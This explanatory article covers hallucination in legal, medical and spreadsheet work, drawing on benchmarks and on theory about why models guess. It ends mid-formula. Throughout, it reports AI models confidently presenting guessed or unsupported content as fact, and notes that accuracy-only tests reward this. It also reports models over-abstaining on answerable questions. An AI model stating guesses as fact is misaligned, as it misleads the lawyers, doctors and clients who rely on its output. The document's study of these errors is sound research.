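# Hallucination in professional document and spreadsheet work: where frontier language models still make errors and how the errors are measured

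## What counts as an error in a professional document

A hallucination is content that a language model presents as fact although it is false or the model's sources do not support it. Lawyers, analysts and doctors now use language models to draft memos, summarise contracts, query workbooks and write up consultations, and some of the output contains hallucinations. The models also make errors that fit this definition less clearly, such as omitting a decisive fact, quoting a clause that an amendment has replaced, or getting a sum wrong. Researchers disagree about which of these errors count as hallucinations, so two tests of the same document can produce very different hallucination rates.

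### From predicting text to working on files

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it and repeats. Training on a very large body of text sets those probabilities, and no step looks up facts. In a closed-book test, the model must answer from memory, without documents or search. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a study of legal research software, illustrates the risk of relying on memory with a question about the year of a court decision. The training text may contain so little about an obscure case that the model produces a realistic but wrong year.

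When a model is given documents, their text becomes part of the input and the model can work from it. The model still writes the answer by the same prediction process, and it can misread a passage or add something from memory. An answer is grounded when the supplied documents support it.

Many products run the model as an agent, which works in steps with tools such as a file reader or code. The software that gives an agent its instructions, tools and limits during a test is called the harness. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), by Garre, Mehta and Chen of the data company Surge AI, tests models on 70 workplace requests about workbooks and data files. Its harness provides a terminal, a file editor and a task tracker, and allows 200 turns and 60 minutes. In longer work, an early mistake can affect more of the later steps. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, warns that agents' mistakes can propagate and compound.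 For example, an agent that misreads a column heading in step three can get every later total wrong.

Graders usually judge such work with a rubric, an expert's list of yes-or-no criteria. One GDP.xlsx task is to find which codes on a medical form identify patients who have not left home in over four weeks, or who have arthritis. Its rubric has seven criteria. One requires all eight codes for housebound patients, another forbids any other code, and a third requires the answer to mention that the baseline form has no arthritis field. An attempt passes only if it meets all seven. The all-criteria pass rate is the share of attempts across a test that meet every criterion in their task's rubric.

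Scores also depend on reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model works on a problem before it answers. In the *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, a set of legal tasks run by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 8.1% at medium effort, 13.3% at high, 12.8% at extra-high and 15.0% at maximum. A hallucination rate or pass rate therefore applies to a model in a particular harness at a particular setting.

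### False about the world, or unsupported by the file

*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the common names for the two main kinds of hallucination. Factuality hallucinations conflict with real-world facts or invent them, while faithfulness hallucinations depart from the prompt, the supplied context or sound logic.

Whether a statement is true and whether it matches its source are separate questions. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a model that is asked where Sherlock Holmes lives after receiving a passage that places him at 221B Baker Street. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, which is true but contradicts the passage. Conversely, if a lease misstates the floor area, a faithful summary repeats the error, and a reviewer who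 checks the summary only against the lease won't find it.

Liu and colleagues' remedy is to specify, for every test, a reference (the article, the database, the public record) and a rule for conflicts between sources. A claim (one statement that a reader can check on its own) is then a hallucination if it is false under that reference and rule. They label claims that the reference does not settle "unknown" and do not automatically count them as hallucinations. Older research on summarisation is stricter and counts anything the input does not support, even if it is true. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026), an Arabic question-answering test, defines faithfulness in the same strict way. For professional documents the strict rule seems the better default, since someone reading a summary of a file will assume that each statement in it came from the file.

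"Grounded" also has two meanings. Computer scientists generally use it to mean faithful to whatever documents the model received. Magesh and colleagues, writing about law, require the sources to be the ones that govern the question. They call an answer misgrounded if its citation does not support it, and they count that as a hallucination even if the statement is true. Their example is an answer that correctly says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning.

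### Errors at the edge of the definition

An omission is a fact that the answer needed and left out, though the source holds it. When Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 answered a GDP.xlsx request about tenancies, it missed three that qualified only through the tenant's right to end the lease early. Those three were on a separate tab of the workbook. Definitions scatter widely here:

- *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026) keeps omission apart from hallucination. A name or number is hallucinated if it appears in the summary but in neither the source nor a reference summary, and omitted if the reference has it and the summary does not.
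- *HAD* (2025) lists "information omission" as a type of hallucination.
- *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (2026) also counts missing information, as "removal" hallucination, and its detector missed more of these cases than of additions.
- Magesh and colleagues code a partly complete answer as correct.

It is useful to separate omissions from hallucinations because a reviewer can test a hallucination by starting from the suspect sentence, but has to start from the source to find an omission. Some errors fit both categories. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), which tests summaries of financial texts, counts a dropped qualifier as hallucination because removing the condition from "the tenant may extend if the landlord agrees" leaves a different and false statement.

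False statements of absence are easy to confuse with abstention, which means saying that one does not know or that the file does not contain the answer. Abstention is often right. *GDP.pdf* (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), a test on professional PDF files, includes questions that cannot be answered from the document and gives credit only for responses that plainly say so. But "the file contains no guarantee" is false if the guarantee is on page 40, and it then counts as a hallucination under both main definitions. "I did not find a guarantee" is safer because it describes only the result of a search, which the reader knows might have missed something.

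Reliance on a superseded clause is harder to catch because the quotation is genuine. In the GDP.pdf tests, models quoted sections of a deed that an amendment had already replaced. A check that only confirms the words appear in the file will miss this error. Magesh and colleagues count this kind of error. In one of their examples, LexisNexis's research tool linked to a real, valid case but relied on that case's account of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. They consider such errors potentially more dangerous than an invented case because the errors are harder to spot.

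A calculation can be wrong even when all the input figures are correct. *From Tokens to Semantics* includes wrong numbers among its ten types of hallucination, and a false total presented as fact also fits the general definition. Calculation errors still deserve their own label in a review, because reviewers find them by redoing the calculation.

### One lease summary, six counts

Suppose that someone buying a business asks a model to summarise the lease on its premises, covering size, rent, any guarantee and every right to end the lease early. The file holds the lease and one later amendment. The model writes:

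1. The lease runs for five years from January 1, 2025.
2. The premises measure 12,000 square feet.
3. The landlord also owns the building next door.
4. Rent is $10,000 a month in the first year and 3% more in the second, so the two years cost $247,200.
5. The tenant may end the lease on six months' notice.
6. The file contains no guarantee of the rent.

Sentence 1 is correct. Sentence 2 matches the lease, but the premises actually measure 11,200 square feet. Sentence 3 is true but isn't in the file. In sentence 4 the model applied the increase to both years; the correct total is $120,000 plus $123,600, or $243,600. Sentence 5 gives the six months from the original lease, but the amendment changed the period to nine. In sentence 6 the model missed a guarantee from the tenant's parent company, which is in a schedule at the back. The summary also omits the landlord's right to end the lease on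 90 days' notice if it sells the building.

| What the reviewer counts as a hallucination | What the reviewer flags | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Invented documents or clauses only | Nothing | 0 |
| Statements that no passage in the file backs | 3, 4, 6 | 3 |
| Statements false about the world | 2, 4, 5, 6 | 4 |
| Statements that the file, as amended, does not support | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 |
| Statements either false or unsupported | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 5 |
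| The same, plus omissions | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and the landlord's right | 6 |

The count of zero reflects a definition that a vendor has used. Magesh and colleagues quote a LexisNexis promise of "hallucination-free" linked citations, which holds only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents. The two counts of four in the table match by coincidence, since the sentences counted are different. The score also depends on the unit of counting. Magesh and colleagues label whole answers, so this summary would count as one hallucinated response, and correcting four of its five false or unsupported sentences might not change the score.

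The errors also differ in severity. Artificial Analysis separates material hallucinations, which would mislead a reader on a point of substance, from minor ones, and only the material ones affect its headline score. The error about the building next door is probably minor, but the wrong notice period is material because a buyer who relied on it could give notice three months too late.

### How researchers have used the word

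Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal et al., October 2026) reviews 91 papers on text with "hallucination" in the title, published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Another 40% counted any factual error, hedged or not, 21% counted output unfaithful to a supplied source, and 4% counted output that contradicts itself.

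Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors on such papers. All but one said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. The sample is small, and Kim and colleagues themselves argue for the confident-error definition, but the respondents answered before they saw the review's hypotheses.

Under that definition, a response is confident unless it explicitly expresses uncertainty, so neither "I don't know" nor "I am not sure, but maybe nine months" counts as a hallucination. The argument for this rule is that a confident error gives the reader no cue to check. But in document work, a model could lower its hallucination rate by hedging every line, which would make a memo of little use to a client. Counting hedged errors separately would avoid this problem without treating them as equal to confident ones.

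### When an inference is legitimate

The measured error rate can change almost fourfold depending on how an error is defined, as a dispute over medical notes shows. A SOAP note records a consultation under four headings: what the patient reports (Subjective), what the examination finds (Objective), the doctor's Assessment and the Plan. In *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), Augnito Research, part of a company that makes clinical documentation software, argues that writing a SOAP note requires interpretation and that literal checks wrongly count sound medical judgments as invented.

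Augnito had a language model write notes from 100 consultation transcripts, then used two language-model judges to grade the notes. The strict judge flagged every claim that the transcript did not explicitly state. The lenient judge accepted paraphrases, equivalent drug names and inferences that a trained clinician would draw, and it could consult medical terminologies. The mean hallucination rate was 35.2% under the strict judge and 9.1% under the lenient one. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%.

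Some of the strict judge's flags are clearly wrong, as when a patient mentions Zestril and the note lists lisinopril, which is the same drug. The real dispute is over diagnoses. One patient describes burning stomach pain that rises into the chest, after six months of daily ibuprofen. The note's Assessment names peptic ulcer disease and acid reflux, though the doctor named neither. Augnito counts both as supported, and *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) similarly defines hallucination as claims supported by neither the input nor medical knowledge.

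The objection to lenient judging is that a note also records what this particular doctor found and decided. Augnito's lenient judge accepted "Alert, in no acute distress", reasoning that the patient's vital signs were normal, but the transcript contains no vital signs. It also accepted a possible specialist referral that the doctor never raised. The same sample note gives the patient's age as 54 and his smoking history as 15 pack-years (a pack-year is a pack a day for a year). The transcript doesn't include his age, and it records only that he smoked for about fifteen years, not how much. The age may have come from his chart, but the quantity looks like a guess.

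The lenient judge's average is close to the human average, but this is weaker support than it seems because two graders can reach similar averages while flagging different claims. The lenient judge was also instructed to choose hallucination only as a last resort, so a low rate is to be expected. The strict judge's rate surely overstates harm, and the lenient judge's may understate it. A workable rule is to accept an inference if a competent reader could reproduce it from the source and the document labels it as an inference, and to reject any new finding, quantity or decision. Under this rule, "likely acid reflux" is acceptable, as would be a correct rent total that the lease never states, but "fifteen pack-years" is an error.

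## Why errors persist as models improve

The usual ways of training and testing models both favour guesses such as "fifteen pack-years". *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, gives a statistical argument for each stage of training. Pretraining, which fits a model to a very large body of text, leaves it with some chance of producing plausible falsehoods even if the text has no errors. Later training is meant to remove them, but most tests that developers use to compare models give credit for a lucky guess but none for "I don't know". A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 and added an experiment on four leading models.

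### Facts that appear only once

The pretraining argument extends an earlier result by Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. It concerns arbitrary facts, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. No rule lets anyone work out such a fact, so a model has to have read it. The result also assumes that the model is calibrated, which means that its probabilities match real frequencies. For example, it rains on about 30% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. The argument has four steps:

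1. Count the facts that appear exactly once in the training text and divide by the number of training documents. By a method that goes back to Alan Turing, this share is close to the probability that the next document would state a fact the training text lacks.
2. A calibrated model must give unseen statements about that much probability in total.
3. The model cannot tell which unseen statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones.
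4. Nearly all of that probability therefore goes to falsehoods.

If half of all posts about lunch state a fact that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model should get about half of its statements about lunch wrong.

The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because Kalai and Vempala assume error-free training text, at most one fact per document and no prompt. They also point out that most published articles get several mentions, so rarity alone does not explain invented references. It probably does not explain invented citations to well-known court cases either. The *Nature* version suggests that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database.

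### From judging text to writing it

The 2025 paper extends the argument to prompts, abstention and other kinds of error. Its central idea is that any model that writes text can also judge text: treat a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. If this classifier makes many mistakes, the model must also write many errors. Without prompts, the inequality is

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

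where

- $V$ and $E$ are the sets of plausible texts that are valid and erroneous, and $|V|$ and $|E|$ are their sizes;
- $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability that the model writes a text in $E$;
- $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the classifier's error rate on an "Is-It-Valid" test. Half the test items come from the training distribution, which is all valid, and half are random picks from $E$. The classifier accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$;
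- $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability of the accepted texts under the model and under the training distribution.

The factor of 2 comes from comparing how often a text appears in the test with how often the model writes it. A false text that the classifier accepts makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice as much. Valid texts that the classifier rejects make up half as much of the test as of the training distribution. A calibrated model writes rejected texts about as often as they occur in the training distribution. Valid texts can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of this output, because the model writes each rejected text with a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so the rest are errors.

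For example, suppose one person's birthday is missing from the training sample. One date is correct and 364 are wrong, so $|V|/|E|$ is 1/364. A model with no information gives every date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It is wrong only about the correct date, but that date makes up half the test, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is 0.5. Since the classifier accepts nothing, $\delta$ is 0. The inequality then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual rate, 364/365, is almost the same.

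The inequality still holds for a model that always writes "I don't know" and so makes no errors. If the training text usually states the date, such a model is badly miscalibrated, so $\delta$ is large and the bound drops below zero. But pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because whenever $\delta$ is above zero, scaling the probabilities of the accepted texts up or down would fit the training text better.

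For arbitrary facts with prompts, Kalai and colleagues derive a second bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $E_c$ is the set of wrong answers to prompt $c$, and $\mathrm{sr}$ is the singleton rate, the number of prompts answered exactly once in the training data, divided by $N$. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model (one with pretraining only) to hallucinate on at least 20% of them, ignoring the formula's correction terms. With those terms included and perfect calibration, the lower bound is about 19% for a billion training examples but under 8% for a million.

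*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), by Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns, tested how rare facts and calibration relate to hallucination. The general pattern held, but its size varied a great deal with model type, capacity and data. The singleton rate, which is the share of facts that appear only once in the training data, is therefore better for identifying risky facts than for predicting an error rate. The terms of a private lease appear in the training text at most once, so a model that states them from memory is probably guessing.

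Better models do avoid some other errors. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, probably because models process tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and counted one. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text and make errors on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) adds causes that arise during text generation, such as ambiguous context.

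### Why tests reward a guess

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, so a guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. In an example from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a model that does not know someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point if it guesses "September 10" and no chance if it says "I don't know". Of the ten influential benchmarks the paper reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale, and under its instructions "I don't know" could score lower than an answer with factual errors.

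Professional rubrics can have the same flaw. If a criterion asks for the notice period in a lease, a model that reports not finding it and a model that invents one both fail. An all-criteria pass rate treats the two alike unless the rubric credits abstention, as in GDP.pdf.

The *Nature* paper compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a closed-book test of 4,326 short factual questions. The researchers ran the test once with the plain questions and once with an added instruction to always make a best guess.

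| Instruction | Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| None | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Always guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| Always guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without an instruction to guess, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives almost four times as many wrong answers. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. The large difference in hallucination therefore comes mostly from how often each model guesses, and very little from differences in knowledge.

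### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests deduct points for wrong answers and state the deduction in the question. The test sets a confidence threshold, $t$. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. A model whose answer has a probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

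which is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t$ = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 preprint prints 2, a slip that the *Nature* version corrects.) Answering at 60% confidence then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it is better to abstain.

| Threshold $t$ | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
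| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

Penalizing guesses is an old idea, and some tests of what models know already do it. The new part is telling the model the penalty and applying it to mainstream tests instead of special hallucination tests. Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA in February 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple safeguard in which each model answered twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they did not.

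On the plain questions, the safeguard reduced wrong answers but also lowered accuracy for all four models. Gemini's fell from 71% to 61%. When the question stated a rule equivalent to losing one point for a wrong answer, the safeguard raised all four scores, and Gemini's rose from 0.46 to 0.55. A developer who selects for accuracy would therefore reject the safeguard, while one who uses the penalty would adopt it.

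Even when told the rule, the models answered too many questions incorrectly, though they abstained more often as the penalty rose. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that abstained on every question would have scored higher. Newer models may do better.

The experiment shows which choices accuracy scores favour, but not how much those scores have shaped the models that developers release. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though the older o4-mini was more accurate on the plain questions, so accuracy was clearly not its only consideration. The incentive created by accuracy scores is plausibly one cause of persistent guessing, but nobody has measured how much it contributes.

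The proposal also has practical limits, some of which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Users rarely state a confidence threshold, and the scheme does not provide for hedged answers. Models can also become too cautious. In a 50-item test, *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) found that an instruction to abstain eliminated hallucinations in two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but both then declined 10% of the answerable questions. *I-CALM* (2026) also encourages abstention without retraining the model.

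### Is hallucination inevitable?

The theorems do not show that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and Vempala warn against reading theirs that way, and the 2025 paper limits the claim of inevitability to base models. It gives the counterexample of a program that has a calculator and a database of fixed questions and answers, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. OpenAI also argues that a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

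The theorems show that a model cannot match the training distribution closely, make statements about arbitrary facts it has not seen, and avoid errors, all at the same time. Later training can weaken the match to the training distribution. GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers. Kalai and colleagues also cite related theorems showing that a model that generalises beyond its training data either produces some invalid text or fails to produce the full range of valid text.

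The definition of truth also limits the early result. *Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala's framework defines a fact as a statement that can occur in the distribution the training documents come from. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The definition resembles the strict rule for summaries, but it poorly suits a claim about errors in the ordinary sense.

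Another argument for inevitability comes from computability theory. No program can correctly answer every question of certain kinds, such as whether any given program will eventually stop. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) accepts this but notes that a system that abstains on every input never hallucinates. The remaining problem is how large a set of questions a system can be guaranteed to answer correctly while abstaining on the rest. Law firms and banks face the same problem in practice, because a low hallucination rate means little unless they also know what share of questions the model answered.

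Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must contradict a source it has been given, because a checker could compare the output with the source and remove the errors. Hallucinations about a supplied file therefore need a different explanation.

### When the answer is in the file

A model given a document still draws on what it learned in training, and the two can point to different answers. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) study such conflicts in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. For example, a model might be told about a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" and asked whether this is Albert Einstein or Enrico Fermi. The word "not" rules out Einstein, but the model may choose him anyway because he is so closely associated with special relativity.

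Hu and colleagues express this as a ratio. For each association, they multiply how common it was in training by how strongly it leads to its answer. The odds of the tempting answer over the correct one depend on the ratio of these two products. Their main theorem assumes that the rest of the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two associations. This is a strong assumption, since the purpose of supplying a document is to change that weight. In an extension, the prompt can change the weights by a limited amount, but the answer tied to a sufficiently dominant association is still more likely.

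Their first experiment used 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fit both, followed by one fact that ruled out one of them. One version included only the two names, so the model had to rely on memory, while the other added both scientists' profiles. The researchers switched off web search and separately asked each model about the two facts needed for the answer.

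| Model | Reasoning effort | Errors with names only | Errors with profiles | Share of names-only errors where the model knew both facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.9% | 0.2% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.2% | 0% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Non-reasoning | 37.2% | 3.4% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Reasoning | 10.6% | 0% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 2.5% | 0% | 78% |
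| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 3.1% | 0% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.8% | 0% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.3% | 0% | 53% |

Many of the errors were not due to missing knowledge. At low effort, Claude answered both separate questions correctly for 76% of the items, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those. More reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a lot, GPT a little and Gemini not at all. Gemini's lead may not be meaningful, because it also helped write the questions.

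Giving the models the profiles removed nearly all the errors, which is good evidence for supplying documents. But the profiles were short and the models did not have to search for them, whereas a commercial file may run to hundreds of pages, with the decisive fact in a schedule.

In the second experiment, the models made errors even though the prompt contained the decisive information. Hu and colleagues wrote 500 everyday questions with two options, one of them a tempting shortcut. In one question, an employee is documenting a toll error. Payroll scans receipts, and the toll agency requires the original for a refund. The employee should give payroll a copy, but a model chose the original. Error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. The rates may be higher because the models had to work out what the stated condition implied,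 whereas the profiles gave the needed facts directly.

These rates do not show how often such errors occur in ordinary use, because the questions were designed to provoke them and most offered no way to abstain. The cause is also uncertain. In every setting, models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, whereas a simple bias toward familiar names should have produced more. Hu and colleagues suggest that specific associations, such as one between a person and an award, matter more than fame, but they could not inspect the training data to check.

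A model can also fail because it never reads the relevant passage. An agent decides which files to open, what to search for and when to stop. In the lease example, a search for "guarantee" would miss the parent company's promise if the schedule used the word "surety", and the agent might report that the file contains no guarantee. An agent might also settle early on a wrong interpretation of a workbook and look only for cells that fit it. Kalai and colleagues add that right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing useful.

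### Small error rates over many claims

Long documents can contain errors even when each claim is very reliable. If each of $n$ claims has an independent probability $p$ of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is $1-(1-p)^n$. With 100 claims and a 1% error rate, that chance is about 63%.

| Error rate per claim | 20 claims | 100 claims | 300 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
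| 1% | 18% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 26% |

One reason professionals may keep finding errors as models improve is that a single document can contain many claims. If the error rate per claim falls from 1% to 0.1%, about one in ten memos of 100 claims will still contain an error. For a 95% chance of an error-free memo, the rate would have to fall to about 0.05%, or one claim in 2,000. If users respond to better models by asking for longer reports, they lose some of the gain.

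In practice, errors are often correlated because several claims depend on the same figure or the same reading of a clause. Suppose the 100 claims fall into ten groups of ten, and each group has a 1% chance of being entirely wrong. The average is still one wrong claim per memo, but only about 10% of memos contain any errors, and those have at least ten. In the extreme case, where the 100 claims are either all correct or all wrong, 99% of memos are perfect and 1% are completely wrong. A reviewer who samples a few claims is more likely to notice a group of related errors than a single isolated one, and correcting the shared cause may fix every claim that depends on it.

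The risk of error may also vary between claims. If 90 of 100 claims are certain to be right and the other ten each have a 10% chance of error, the average risk is still 1% and the chance of at least one error is 65%, about the same as when every claim has a 1% risk. But a reviewer who knows which ten are risky has far less to check.

Correlated errors also weaken checks that repeat the same work. If two runs each get a claim wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong only 1% of the time. If both follow the same misleading association, they may both be wrong close to 10% of the time, so their agreement is weak evidence that the claim is right. Hu and colleagues tested error detectors on the scientist questions, using answers from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They scored each detector by how often it ranks a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one, so 0.5 is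 chance. Three detectors based on the model's uncertainty, including one that compares repeated answers, scored between 0.53 and 0.58. A detector that compared the candidates against the full profiles scored 0.99.

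## Checking a long text claim by claim

In Hu and colleagues' scientist test, the best error detector compared each answer with a source. A long document needs the same comparison many times over. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Split the text into claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own.
3. Decide which claims evidence could settle.
4. Find evidence for each of those.
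5. Label each claim as supported or not.
6. Compute a score from the labels.

Every step can add errors of its own, and a mistake in an early step affects all the later ones.

### FActScore and its assumptions

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set the pattern. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and checked the results against Wikipedia. Annotators broke each biography into short statements with one piece of information each, starting from a draft split by a language model. Other annotators then labelled each statement as supported, not supported or irrelevant. The score of one response is the share of its claims that the source supports:

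$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

Here $y$ is the response, $A_y$ is its list of claims and $C$ is the source. A system's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it answers. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 71.5%.

Those systems are obsolete, but the reason for counting claims instead of sentences still holds. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. The labels also showed that ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, and that all three systems made more errors later in a biography.

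Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic checker. Its scores came within 2% of the human ones. That figure compares total scores, so passing a false claim can cancel out failing a true one.

The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not conflict with itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, restates these assumptions. Biographies checked against Wikipedia satisfy them fairly well, but the lease file from the earlier example violates all three. Lawyers could argue over some inferences, the notice period matters far more than the building next door, and the amendment conflicts with the original lease.

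### Splitting the text and keeping the context

A simple split of the lease summary's sentence about rent gives three claims: the first year's rent, the 3% increase and the two-year total. Only the total is false, so the sentence scores 67%. A finer split might add two true claims, "the tenant pays rent monthly" and "the rent rises in the second year", which would raise the same sentence's score to 80%. Claim-level scores are therefore comparable only if the same software, with the same settings, split the texts into claims.

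Splitting a text into claims can also create errors that the writer never made, for instance by omitting the condition that a tenant needs the landlord's consent to extend a lease. A claim such as "It ends in 2029" cannot be checked until someone replaces "it" with the name of the contract.

Two methods from 2024 handle missing context differently. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) adds a separate step that rewrites vague references. VeriScore reads the surrounding sentences while it extracts each claim, so it doesn't need the rewriting step, as *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) explains. *TriQua* (2026) tests whether the original text implies each extracted claim, whether the claim stands alone and how the extraction handled its qualifiers. It also treats checking a claim directly, without splitting it, as a strong baseline for short but complex claims, so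 splitting a single dense clause may do more harm than good.

*EAVer* (2026) scores the splitter against a list of claims that people have approved, penalising both missing and surplus claims. It matches claims between the two lists by how similar their wording is, which is a weak test for contracts because "six months' notice" and "nine months' notice" differ by only one word.

### Which claims can be checked

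A memo contains advice, opinions and hypothetical cases as well as factual claims. FActScore treated every statement as checkable, and its extraction method was specific to biographies. SAFE covered other subjects and dropped claims it judged irrelevant to the question, but according to the VeriScore paper, it also dropped many checkable ones. VeriScore extracts only claims that can be checked against evidence.

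How irrelevant claims are counted can change a score more than a new model does. Perplexity often copied search results that had little to do with the person it was writing about, and Min and colleagues counted those claims as failures. Leaving them out would have raised its score from 71.5% to about 85%.

In professional work, filtering out opinions can also hide errors. A checker may discard "The landlord's position is weak" as an opinion, but it may rest on a misreading of the amendment. If the memo never states that reading separately, no claim on the list will contain the error.

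### Finding evidence and labelling the claim

SAFE and VeriScore both search the web for each claim. Search results often show only a snippet, which may not contain enough to judge whether the claim is true, so FaStFact, a 2025 method described in *ElementCheck* (2026), collects longer passages. To save money, it also skips some searches when the model is confident about a claim. That is reasonable for well-known public facts, but a model has no good basis for confidence about a private lease.

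Some claims can't be checked against a single passage. To confirm that a file contains no guarantee, the checker has to read the whole file. Min and colleagues met the same problem when a biography credited the actress Julia Faye with a part in *Cleopatra*. Her Wikipedia page didn't mention the film and the film's page didn't mention her, so the annotators had to infer from these omissions that the claim was unsupported.

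"Not supported" is therefore a mixed category. When Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims, they found that 13 contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia and seven resembled the *Cleopatra* example. Five were subjective, one was irrelevant, one traced back to an inconsistency in Wikipedia, and three were annotator mistakes. In a document review, it is worth separating at least "contradicted" from "not found", because a contradicted claim calls for a correction, while one that was not found calls for a further search.

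The evidence used to check claims also determines what the score measures. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) checks each claim in a summary against the source document and web evidence together. A claim the document does not support can therefore pass on web evidence, so the score does not show whether the summary is grounded in the document.

### From labels to a score

FActScore measures precision, the share of stated claims that are right. A biography consisting of one correct sentence would score 100%. VeriScore adds a measure of how much the response covers. In the form that *Only Say What You Know* (2026) gives, with $S$ supported claims out of $|A|$, the score is the harmonic mean of $P$ and $R$:

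$$P=\frac{S}{|A|},\qquad R=\min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right),\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

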